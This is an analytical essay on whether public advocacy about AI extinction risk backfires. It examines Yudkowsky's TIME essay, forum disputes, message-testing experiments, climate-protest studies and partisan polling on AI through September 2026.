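# Can backfire from AI-risk advocacy be detected?

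## What would count as backfire, and who expects it?

AI-risk advocacy is the effort to persuade people that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, and that governments and companies should act to prevent it. The people who worry about this have historically worked mostly behind the scenes, as Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* recounts. They did research and used inside influence, trying to persuade AI companies, officials and experts directly. Public advocacy is aimed at everyone else, through essays, books, media work, protests and campaigns. People who agree about the danger disagree, sometimes sharply, over whether public advocacy helps or harms their cause. Much of the argument takes place on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, and LessWrong, an older forum with many of the same users.

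### The TIME essay

An early test case was a March 29, 2023 essay in TIME by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for some twenty years. He was responding to an open letter that asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, which he thought was far too little. He expected superhuman AI, if built under anything like the conditions at the time, to kill everyone on Earth. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted states to shut down the large clusters of GPUs (the chips that train AI systems), cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lower the cap as algorithms improved, and track every GPU sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, he thought the others should be willing to "destroy a rogue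 datacenter by airstrike" and to run some risk of nuclear exchange.

Two days later Yudkowsky added that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first. He meant that the allied countries should strike the data center even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. By then a harsher reading was going around, as in Vice's headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. At a White House briefing, the reporter Peter Doocy asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about Yudkowsky's prediction. She laughed and remarked on his delivery, according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. The laugh was also in the headline of Asher's (2023) article for The Independent, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*. An opinion column in BusinessWorld, *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023), mentioned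 Yudkowsky's "numerous critics". Pirate Wires' hostile commentary, *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, nevertheless judged the essay "wildly successful" as propaganda, and some forum users also counted the White House question as a success because the topic had never got that far before.

Forum users reported similarly mixed reactions, mostly secondhand. One EA Forum user, who works in global health and does not follow AI closely, relayed anecdotes of outsiders who thought the essay read like the work of a terrorist organization, and knew of communities it would put off. Another predicted that the field would lose credibility with people who cared about AI safety but still wanted to use AI to improve the world. A commenter sent the essay to four friends outside the field. One couldn't see why an AI would want to kill everyone but thought it sensible to slow down drastically, given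 what experts believed. Another favored safeguards but found the essay overwrought. A LessWrong user mentioned a "very non-technical friend" who had forwarded the link unprompted.

Much of this is people predicting how other people will react, and none of it is measurement. In the week after the open letter came out, YouGov asked US adults about a pause on AI research, and between 58 and 61 percent supported one, depending on the wording. The research group Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and got 51 percent. In late August 2023, support for a six-month pause stood at 58 percent. These figures are evidence against mass revulsion at the idea of stopping AI, but they all come from after the essay, and they don't separate people who had heard of it from people who hadn't. Nobody appears to have measured opinion both before and after the essay. Even if someone had, a change could have been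 due to the essay, the open letter that came out alongside it, or the release of GPT-4 earlier the same month.

### What the word means

An advocacy campaign backfires when it makes an outcome worse, on a measure the advocates care about, than it would have been without the campaign. If *S*₁ is the outcome with the campaign and *S*₀ is the counterfactual outcome without it, the campaign's effect is *S*₁ − *S*₀, which is negative when the campaign backfires.

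Only *S*₁ can be observed, so a trend in the polls is weak evidence of whether a campaign backfired. Suppose support for regulating AI is at 50 percent, a campaign runs, and support rises to 53. If some other event would have raised it to 56 without the campaign, the campaign lowered support by 3 points. Or suppose support falls from 50 to 48 but would have fallen to 44 without the campaign. The campaign then raised support by 4 points, though the polls make it look like a failure.

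A weak effect is not backfire. If one message raises support by 6 points and another raises it by 2, choosing the second wastes an opportunity but doesn't make anything worse. The same is true of choosing a message that has no effect. Critics often have good evidence that a campaign is weak but talk as if they had shown that it is harmful.

Polarization, a widening gap between the views of party supporters, is also distinct from backfire, though it can be a step towards it. Suppose that before a campaign, 60 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans support a law, and afterwards 75 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans do. If the parties are the same size, average support has risen by 10 points, from 59 to 69 percent, while the gap between the parties has grown from 2 points to 12. This should please anyone who wants as many supporters as possible, since support rose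 in both parties. Someone who needs votes from both parties in a legislature might still worry, but only if they also assume that the gap will lead politicians to treat the issue as belonging to one side.

Forum threads also often confuse the claim that advocacy for a pause backfires with the claim that a pause would be bad. Several commenters on the TIME essay objected that bombing data centers could start a nuclear war, or that during a thirty-year delay people would die whom AI-assisted medicine might have saved. Supporters of a pause acknowledge the danger of an overhang, in which algorithms keep improving while a pause limits computing power, and the next large training run might then produce a sudden and dangerous jump in ability. These are objections to the policy, and they would hold even if the campaign for it went perfectly. A campaign for an excellent policy could still backfire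 by driving people away from it.

### Routes to harm

The simplest fear is that advocacy puts off its audience. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* (Thane Ruthenis, 2025) explains how this could happen, drawing on research on changing public opinion. Ruthenis argues that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, especially the first time, and that a failed attempt leaves them knowing a bit more and harder to persuade. If most people first meet the idea of AI catastrophe through what looks like a fringe protest, the field may have used up its best chance with them. He adds that a protest conveys less than a flyer about the reasons behind it, and that onlookers may feel wary of any organized group opposing something they don't understand. AI companies could then encourage newspapers to link the protesters with vandalism or violence.

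Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of the protest group PauseAI, is among the strongest defenders of public advocacy, but she regards partisanship as its biggest downside. In her nightmare scenario, Donald Trump announces that he wants to pause AI. This would be a party cue, a signal from a leader that shows supporters which side of an issue is theirs, and such cues also influence opponents. Overnight, people who dislike Trump would start to find a pause unsavory and drift towards those who want AI to go faster. Elmore does not think advocates can do much to prevent this. But she expects politicians to fight over AI whether or not safety advocates speak up. If she is right, much of the harm would happen without the advocacy and so cannot count as backfire.

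A campaign could also make companies and officials less willing to listen to the field, even if it doesn't change public opinion. Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), argues that few people know the arguments for AI safety in any detail, so a visible movement would define the whole field for everyone else, and opponents would blame researchers and policy experts for its worst moments. Opponents already have incidents to cite. Transformer reported that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat purportedly made by an activist. After an attack in 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* noted that the person implicated had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack. Opponents could use that link, but it would take further evidence to show that any official has stopped taking a researcher's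 calls because of it.

In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI and noted the conflict of interest, feared that pause campaigning would damage the field from within. He worried it would attract people who oppose useful technical research because such research makes AI companies look responsible, much as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power. He described two contrasting futures for the field but conceded that they were caricatures. A commenter reversed them, imagining technical researchers who achieve too little too late and a public movement that wins legislation and enormous funding.

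The remaining way advocacy could backfire is by raising the alarm too early. In 2023 a writer on the EA Forum cautiously suggested that the year's outreach may have been "too successful too soon". Prominent scientists had warned of extinction, and politicians had staked some of their reputation on the issue. The writer thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away, perhaps 15 to 40. If so, the public would spend years enjoying AI's benefits and putting up with its ordinary harms without seeing the predicted catastrophe. By 2028 the alarm of 2023 would look silly, just as the real danger was approaching and advocates most needed to be believed. The writer did not conclude that the outreach was wrong, but advised advocates to say openly that the timing is unknown, avoid antagonizing researchers who study AI's present harms, and plan for the embarrassment of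 politicians who had spoken up.

One commenter replied that AI would keep doing impressive things through the 2030s, so few people would look back on the warnings as a false alarm. The author called this "plausible-to-likely" and a strong counterargument. Another commenter disagreed, expecting the public to see mostly benefits and conclude that the "doomers" had slowed down something wonderful. No 2023 poll could have shown who was right, because the feared loss of credibility would appear only years later, and the post's own example year has still not come. The argument also applies only if dangerous AI is slow to arrive, which is one of the most disputed questions in the field.

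### What each side offers as evidence

Leicht makes the most developed case against a popular movement, and it goes beyond damage to experts' credibility. He argues that movements hold together around simple, fixed demands, while useful AI safety policy keeps changing with the technology. A movement formed around a pause at GPT-4's level of ability would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. Members also can't tell whether they are winning. Road safety campaigners could count deaths and move on from seat belts to speed limits, but there is no such count for the risk of extinction. Other causes with more immediate appeal, such as jobs, the environment or dislike of technology companies, would therefore gradually take over the movement.

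Leicht adds that politicians listen to public worry about AI because they think it is spontaneous, and he thinks this helped sink a proposed federal ban on state AI laws in 2025. Once they learn that wealthy funders have been organizing it, they may discount all of it, including the part that would have existed anyway. He would rather see narrow groups that speak for a real constituency, such as artists concerned about copyright. He accepts that much research finds a positive "radical flank effect", in which a movement's most radical groups increase support for its moderates, when the public can tell the two apart. He doubts that the public could do so here, partly because the same funders may support both.

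This is a careful argument about how politics works, but it relies mostly on analogies. One is to the campaign for Brexit, whose energy did not transfer to other causes. Another is to the damage AI safety's reputation suffered from the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency fraudster who had been a prominent effective altruist. The closest he comes to direct observation is his report that senior US officials already watch where AI safety money comes from and dismiss advice they can trace to major funders. That evidence is about funders and policy groups, so he can only infer that it extends to the public.

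Elmore's case rests on combining outside pressure with inside influence. She argues that companies have little reason to concede anything to polite experts unless the alternative is worse for them. Her model is animal welfare, where one organization can publicly attack a meat producer while another praises the same firm for investing in alternatives to slaughter. She also argues that radical demands make moderate ones look reasonable, and that if safety advocates keep quiet, the public will hear about AI from the industry instead. She thinks the risk of tainting insiders was greater when the community was tiny, and that too many different people now talk about AI risk for one group's behavior to discredit them all.

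As evidence, she cites polls and historical movements, including those for the abolition of slavery, votes for women and the prohibition of alcohol in the United States. The polls are encouraging because they show that many people already agreed with her, but they don't measure what campaigning adds. The historical examples are all movements that got what they wanted, so they don't show how often campaigns fail or do damage. Prohibition is also an odd example, since it lasted only thirteen years.

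Ruthenis's position is between these two. He thinks researchers, officials and heavy users of social media have mostly made up their minds, and he wants to reach ordinary people through newspapers, podcasts and comedians. He even asks for more pieces like the TIME essay, though he later cites its lines about airstrikes and nuclear risk as an example of giving opponents too much to attack. He objects to small protests held too early. He argues that protests grow by showing sympathetic people that others share their view. The first protest draws people who will stand up alone, the next draws people who needed to see that many others first, and so on. If most of the public has no view yet, this process can't start, and the protest only makes a bad first impression, which he wrote would be "lethal" to later persuasion.

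A protest organizer, apparently Elmore, replied that this was a strong conclusion with no evidence. Ruthenis asked what evidence she had that small protests help. She answered that they are the only way to get to large ones, and that "the backfire supposition" was the baseless part. Ruthenis said that many people on the forums share his worry about how the public sees protesters, and that this is some evidence. It is weak evidence, because people with similar backgrounds can easily make the same wrong guess about strangers, which was roughly her complaint. By then he was claiming only that small protests *might* be bad without groundwork, which is much easier to defend than his original claim. When he asked what research her own confidence was based on, she said that no good dataset exists and that historical cases have endless uncontrolled variables, but that she was still confident in her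 model of social change.

Other commenters were more concrete. The organizer of the San Francisco protests said attendance had stayed at about 25 to 40 people, and one critic took a lack of growth as a sign that a movement is unlikely to take off. That would point to a weak effect, not to backfire. A PauseAI volunteer suggested that Ruthenis hand out flyers in a busy street with a clipboard and keep count, and predicted that between a quarter and a half of people would be open to the idea of extinction risk. Ruthenis welcomed this as the kind of information he had wanted. The count would still miss people who walk past, and it would measure how receptive the others are, but not whether meeting an activist had changed their minds in either direction.

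People who tell activists to stop need a reason to expect harm. People who raise money for a campaign also need a reason to expect it to do good, and a lack of evidence of harm doesn't give them one. The thread lacked a comparison of how similar people answered the same questions before and after a protest. Climate researchers have made such comparisons. In a British case covered in *Protest movements*, they surveyed a new sample at each of three points around a series of disruptive protests. Only 18 percent of respondents supported the protests, but the researchers found no drop in support for climate policy.

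## Do warnings and protests put the public off?

Researchers can supply the missing counterfactual with an experiment that randomly assigns people to see a warning or nothing, then asks everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the answers from the group that saw nothing estimate what the others would have thought without the warning. If the warning puts people off, those who saw it should be less worried, or less willing to support action, than those who saw nothing. Several teams have tested messages about AI risk, but not all included a group that saw nothing.

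### Warnings against silence

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, did include a control group, which read no headlines. The other participants read five headlines with short introductory texts about AI catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The three online experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. They tested a common complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from the damage AI already does. For an advocate who cares about both, that distraction would be a kind of backfire.

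Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of it. People who read the catastrophe headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point version of the question, the rise was 0.31 points, but it could have been due to chance after they corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. In the first experiment, the headlines also raised ratings of AI's capacity for present harm by 0.18 points out of five.

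The one worrying result came from the second experiment, in which readers of the catastrophe headlines gave ratings 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale when asked how much present harms would matter if they occurred. After correction, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The same question in the third experiment produced a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, too small to distinguish from zero.

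This is good evidence that a warning about AI catastrophe doesn't repel the average reader, but the warning was mild. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that each group's headlines would differ in content but not in tone, and tone is a large part of what critics of the TIME essay disliked. The reported outcomes are also beliefs about AI, and someone could come to think AI is more dangerous while deciding that the people campaigning about it are cranks.

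### Warnings against other warnings

Critics more often cite a different kind of test, which ranks messages against each other. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

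The method cannot detect backfire. A simple score for a message is *B* − *W*, where *B* is the number of times people picked it as the most compelling and *W* is the number of times they picked it as the least. Every question produces one pick of each kind, so the scores of all 18 messages add up to zero. Some will be negative even if every message would make people more likely to act.

Suppose 20 percent of people would contact a representative after reading about jobs and 12 percent after reading about extinction. If 10 percent would have done so anyway, both messages work, but the extinction message is weaker. If 15 percent would have done so anyway, the extinction message has backfired. The jobs message does better in both cases, so researchers can distinguish them only by including a group that reads neither message.

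Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to build public concern about AI. They and their colleagues also give psychological reasons to expect extinction messages to fail, such as that reminders of death make people defensive and that few people can connect an AI takeover with anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they inferred this from research in other fields and have no direct experimental evidence for it about AI. Hoes and Gilardi's readers rated catastrophe as more plausible, which suggests that any defensiveness wasn't strong enough to make them dismiss the danger. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a movement built around catastrophic risk would probably be "difficult, or even counterproductive". Their message test gives some evidence that it would be difficult, but none that it would be counterproductive.

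Campaigners also quote a randomized trial from March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements. The lab had 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. Extinction reportedly scored 14 out of 100, the lowest of any harm, while environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and damage to relationships 38. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab rescaled its results to the strongest message, so the 14 is probably not a percentage of people. If zero stands for people who read nothing, then reading about extinction left people slightly more willing to act than reading nothing.

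The lab's trial may not have had a group that saw no message. Its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors back individual projects, looks like an early plan for the trial. It describes eight conditions testing different AI harms and doesn't mention a group without a message. More than a quarter of the participants reportedly signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is a better measure than stated willingness, but it also needs a comparison group before we can tell whether a message made people more or less likely to sign.

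Rankings also depend on what else is on the list. Jobs ranked first in the American test, which had no environmental theme, but only in the middle of the British one. The wording within a theme can matter too. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes another message experiment, in which the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was invented, while the others came from news reports. A hypothetical disaster can evidently hold people's attention if it happens to a particular person. Trippenbach and colleagues, however, found that the theme made more difference than how a message presented it.

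### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied people who heard an advocate in person, a situation that none of the experiments above resembles. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. In March 2026 he gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the book's argument. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

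Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority grew from 73 to 85 percent.

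So a blunt version of the argument, delivered by one of its best-known proponents, did not put this audience off, but the audience was unusual. Before Soares spoke, the median attendee put the risk at around 50 percent, while the median AI researcher answering a similar question in 2023 put it at 5 percent. People put off by the book's title had presumably not come. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey, and if some of them left because the talk irritated them, the results would miss the reaction that critics worry about. There was also no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge.

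The newcomers are the most interesting group, given Ruthenis's fear of failed first attempts at persuasion. Their views shifted the most, and none of the 15 came away less worried.

### Did concern about losing control halve?

A statistic circulating among people who work on AI safety seems to show harm on a much larger scale. The Seismic Foundation reportedly found that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, while campaigners talked more about extinction.

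Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) is based on interviews in June 2025 with about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. One round of interviews can't measure a change over two years, so the 67 percent must come from an unidentified earlier survey. Without knowing that survey's question and which countries it covered, we can't tell whether the two numbers are comparable. The press release for Seismic's report doesn't include the fall among its key findings. Trippenbach and colleagues, who draw on the same report, describe concern about loss of control as "holding steady" at around 60 percent across various polls.

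Small differences in how pollsters ask and count can produce a gap this large. In Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI*, a survey of 1,509 American adults in the summer of 2025, 85 percent were concerned about losing human oversight: 31 percent extremely, 27 percent very and 27 percent somewhat. A pollster who left out the "somewhat" answers would report 58 percent, and one who counted only the "extremely" answers would report 31 percent. Comparing those two figures would suggest that concern had nearly halved, even if nobody had changed their mind.

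A trend is more trustworthy when the same organization repeats the same question. Pew Research Center surveys a panel recruited by randomly sampling American home addresses. New Space Economy's *New Poll* (2025) reports that the share of people Pew found to be more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 50 percent in 2025. In a yearly survey by the organization Fathom, reported in Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025), concern went from 30 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025, a rise small enough to be sampling error. Neither survey supports the idea that the public has been calming down, but neither included a question specifically about loss of control, so worry about that could have fallen while general unease grew.

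Even a real fall wouldn't show that campaigning had caused it. Over those two years, many people started using chatbots for ordinary tasks, which might by itself have made a takeover seem far-fetched. Also, too few people probably noticed the campaigning for it to have changed the minds of a third of the population. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout, with a small peak in May 2023, when prominent scientists signed a statement on extinction risk.

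### Disliking protesters and rejecting their cause

Protests differ from warnings because onlookers react to the protesters and the disruption as well as to the argument. Most of the evidence comes from studies of climate campaigns, many of them British. In most of these studies, people disapprove of the protesters without abandoning the cause.

The British surveys that found no drop in support for climate policy were about Just Stop Oil, a group opposed to new fossil fuel projects, whose activists blockaded oil depots and refineries in April 2022. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* describes the surveys, which Social Change Lab commissioned from YouGov, with about 2,000 people in each. By the last one, 56 percent opposed the protests. But average support for the group's policy goals, which the surveys asked about without mentioning whose they were, went from 4.61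 to 4.67 on a seven-point scale. The margin of error ran from a fall of 0.03 standard deviations to a rise of 0.10, so anything more than a very small immediate backlash is unlikely. A reader suggested that a few days might be too soon to see a backlash, and the lab agreed that its surveys would have missed one that developed weeks later.

Experiments show a similar split between how people view protesters and how they view the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes research by Jarren Nylund and colleagues, in which 178 Australian students and 511 British adults read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded a building and spray-painted it. Participants thought the activists in the blockade were more immoral and supported them less. But in the British sample, reading about the blockade left people more concerned about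 climate change and more inclined to act than reading about the rally did. The research compared the two protests only with each other, so it can't show how the effects of either differ from those of no protest.

Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from a trial that did make that comparison. The researchers collected every mainstream British news article about disruptive environmental protest over two years and drew 100 at random, favoring those with more readers. They gave one article each to 2,573 people and none to another 649. Reading an article is closer to how most people encounter a protest, through their newspaper's account of it. Among those given an article, support for three environmental policies was 3 percent higher, from a base of 47, and more people named the environment as one of the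 country's top problems. But 5 percent fewer agreed with the statement "I see myself as an environmentalist", from a base of 54.

Whether those protests backfired therefore depends on which outcome an advocate cares about. When the researchers asked twelve colleagues which result was more important, six leaned towards policy support, one chose the loss of identity, and five thought it too uncertain to call. The experiment suggests that the protests were, if anything, holding policy support up. But the researchers note that British attitudes to the environment were getting worse over the period, so someone who saw only that trend would probably have blamed the activists.

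The largest protest in this literature is Extinction Rebellion's occupation of five road junctions in central London for ten days in April 2019. Kenward and Brick (2024), in *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom*, followed a representative sample of 832 people, 442 of whom were still responding at the end. Kenward took part in the protests, and Extinction Rebellion collected the data through polling companies. The share of people who had heard of the group rose from 9 to 50 percent. Concern about the environment rose slightly, by 0.16 standard deviations, and answers about it did not become more spread out. Answers about support for the disruption itself did become more spread out, by 0.36 standard deviations, with no clear change in the average. Kenward and Brick call this polarization, but they measured how far individuals stood from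 the average, not the gap between parties.

During the protest's first two days, they also showed 1,441 other people either news about it or an unrelated video. A video made by the activists raised support for disruption considerably, and a BBC report raised it a little. A Daily Mail article didn't affect support for disruption, but slightly lowered people's intentions to take part in activism. None of the three changed average concern about the environment, so the rise in the national sample might have had other causes, such as the school strikes or a David Attenborough documentary that year. In an exploratory analysis, the activists' video seemed to increase concern among people who thought of themselves as environmentalists and reduce it among those who didn't.

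### Where the cause itself lost support

Kenward and Brick cite experiments by Feinberg and colleagues in which protests that people saw as extreme reduced support for the movement behind them. In Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals*, disruptive animal-rights protests appeared to worsen attitudes towards animals, support for changing how society treats them and people's willingness to help. This is backfire in the full sense, because it harmed support for the cause itself. The effect may be brief, since the lab's later research suggested that the initial backlash does not last. Social Change Lab tends to find in favor of protest, and its founder worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, so its negative result deserves some weight.

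The evidence on radical flanks is also mixed. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab had YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and to identify with it more, as a positive radical flank effect would produce. Support for climate policies rose too, but it tended to rise slightly less among people whose awareness had grown more, though this link was weak enough to be due to chance.

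The UN climate conference COP27 overlapped with the protests, so people following the news would have heard about both. Social Change Lab argues that coverage of the conference can't explain the whole pattern, because it should also have linked awareness of the protests to support for climate policy. That is reasonable, but people weren't randomly assigned to pay attention to Just Stop Oil, and asking about both groups together may have made the more moderate Friends of the Earth look better. There was also weak evidence that people who initially had little sympathy for Friends of the Earth became less supportive of climate policy as they learned more about the protesters. Protests could therefore attract members to a movement's moderate groups while alienating some of the skeptics it needs to persuade.

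### From motorways to AI companies

By the time climate campaigners blocked roads, most British people had cared about climate change for years. Nylund suggests that this is why disliking the activists didn't turn people against their cause. Views about AI are probably less settled. In Seismic's five-country survey, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Loosely held opinions may be easier to shift in either direction, so an AI protest could do more good or more harm than the climate studies suggest.

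The radical flank result is even harder to apply to AI safety. Social Change Lab thought the effect might work best in large movements, where the public can easily tell radicals from moderates. Nearly everyone in its survey had heard of Just Stop Oil, and Friends of the Earth has been well known in Britain for decades. Few people could name one AI-safety organization, let alone both a radical one and a moderate one. Leicht doubts that the effect would help AI safety for a similar reason.

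But AI protests have been much smaller. Extinction Rebellion became known to half the country in under two weeks, while the San Francisco AI protests drew a few dozen people and PauseAI's largest, in London in February 2026, drew around 300. A protest that hardly anyone hears about can't change national opinion much, even if it affects passers-by, and a legal gathering gives them less to resent than a blocked motorway. So far, such protests have probably had almost no effect on the wider public. That could change if one became a major news story. Vandeweerdt's design would then work well, with researchers showing some people a random selection of the coverage and others none, and asking everyone about AI policy without mentioning the protesters.

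## Has campaigning made AI risk a party issue?

Democrats and Republicans mostly agree that AI is dangerous. They disagree more about slowing it down, and far more about how Donald Trump is handling it. Critics of public advocacy fear that campaigning will polarize the issue until one party treats AI safety as the other's cause. Polls show gaps between the parties, but some existed before the national argument that began in September 2026, and it is hard to attribute any of them to campaigners.

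### The parties in the polls

An October 2025 study of 403 Americans by Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, provides some evidence that AI was not yet a party issue. Travis M. reported in *What's scaring people about AI?* that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. More conservative participants worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination caused by AI, but not about the other 14 problems on the list. However, the study could easily have missed a modest party difference because it was small and its statistical model included three overlapping measures of conservatism, which makes the effect of any one of them harder to detect.

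*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed a much larger sample of 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. It also found that ideology didn't predict support for regulation. But that result pooled the countries, and only 2,012 participants were American, so it could have missed an ideological divide that exists only in the United States.

American polls from the same months did find gaps between the parties. In Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), a November survey, 78 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans did not trust AI companies to prioritize safety. In a December Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favored a careful approach to AI, and Democrats favored it more than Republicans did.

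*AI Toplines* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a detailed survey of 1,007 likely voters from June 2026. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a September Politico poll that split respondents by their 2024 vote. *Trump and AI* (2026) covers another 1,007 likely voters, surveyed on September 15 and 16. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reports a poll from September 18 to 21, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28.

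| Poll | Answer | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | Losing control is a serious risk that Congress should address | 87 | 82 | 5 |
| AI Policy Institute, June | "Mostly concerned" about AI | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Prefer a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation | 73 | 56 | 17 |
| Politico, in Landymore, September | At least a moderate chance that AI destroys humanity | 70 (Harris voters) | 60 (Trump voters) | 10 |
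| Politico, in Landymore, September | Pause development | 58 (Harris voters) | 44 (Trump voters) | 14 |
| *Trump and AI*, September | Safety before innovation | 80 | 73 | 7 |
| *Trump and AI*, September | Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4 | 40 | 36 |
| YouGov, September | AI's risks are very serious | 53 | 29 | 24 |
| AP-NORC, in Labow, September | AI is developing too fast | 76 | 54 | 22 |

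The gap between the parties tends to be small when people are asked about control and larger when they are asked about speed. That was already true in June, so September's events can't fully explain the 22-point gap over speed. June's 12-point gap in concern and YouGov's 24-point gap don't show that partisanship doubled over the summer, because the pollsters used different questions and samples. Equally loose comparisons would suggest that the parties had converged. In June, 74 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans wanted the government to focus on safety review over AI opportunity, a gap of 12 points. By mid-September, the gap over putting safety before innovation was only 7 points.

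*Trump and AI* doesn't name its pollster. The most likely candidate is the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulating AI. The institute's *New Polling* (2026) describes its method in almost identical words, as an online sample of likely voters "fielded over web panels", and the institute's June poll has the same layout. But the poll that Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, published in 2025 also has that layout, so these similarities suggest the institute was the pollster but don't prove it.

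### Agreeing on the risk, disagreeing on the president

In that survey, only 4 percent of Democrats approved of Trump's AI policy, but the same share approved of his overall performance, so their answers about AI mostly reflected their opinion of him. The Republican answers are more informative. While 77 percent approved of his overall performance, only 40 percent approved of his AI policy, and another 42 percent weren't sure. In addition, 73 percent put safety first themselves, while 42 percent thought Trump put innovation first, so at least 15 percent of Republicans must have disagreed with what they thought was his priority.

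China accounts for some of the disagreement over speed. A voter may believe that AI could kill everyone and still oppose a pause, because they expect China to carry on regardless, so that the danger would remain and the United States would lose its lead. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead of other countries. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which Republicans cared more than Democrats about competing with countries like China, while similar shares of both parties wanted AI kept under human control. Trump cites China as his reason for not slowing down. Some Republicans will have reached that view on their own and others will have picked it up from him, and a single poll can't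 separate the two groups.

There are hints that Republicans follow the administration towards regulation as well as away from it. When the AI Policy Institute's June survey described the federal government's existing work with AI companies on safety tests, 65 percent of Republicans supported government testing, against 56 percent of Democrats. When the same survey offered a choice between required and voluntary review, without mentioning the administration, 70 percent of Democrats chose required review, against 62 percent of Republicans. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which advocates AI regulation, told 750 Republican voters in its *National Tracking Poll* (2026) that Trump was considering a plan to test advanced AI before release, and 77 percent backed the plan. ARI could have measured the influence of Trump's name by leaving it out for a random half of the sample.

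Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. AP-NORC found that 23 percent of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll that put Republicans ahead by 42 to 40. In April, a Fox News poll (2026) put Democrats ahead by 51 to 46. All three leads could be sampling error.

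### September 2026

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a Twitter thread that passed 173 million views. Landymore quotes him accusing the company of "gambling with our lives". *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Tyler Johnston, Model Republic, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. News outlets covered AI risk for weeks, and the heads of several AI companies endorsed a slower pace. The polling firm Blue Rose Research found that AI's salience, the attention people give it, rose more in a week than in the previous year.

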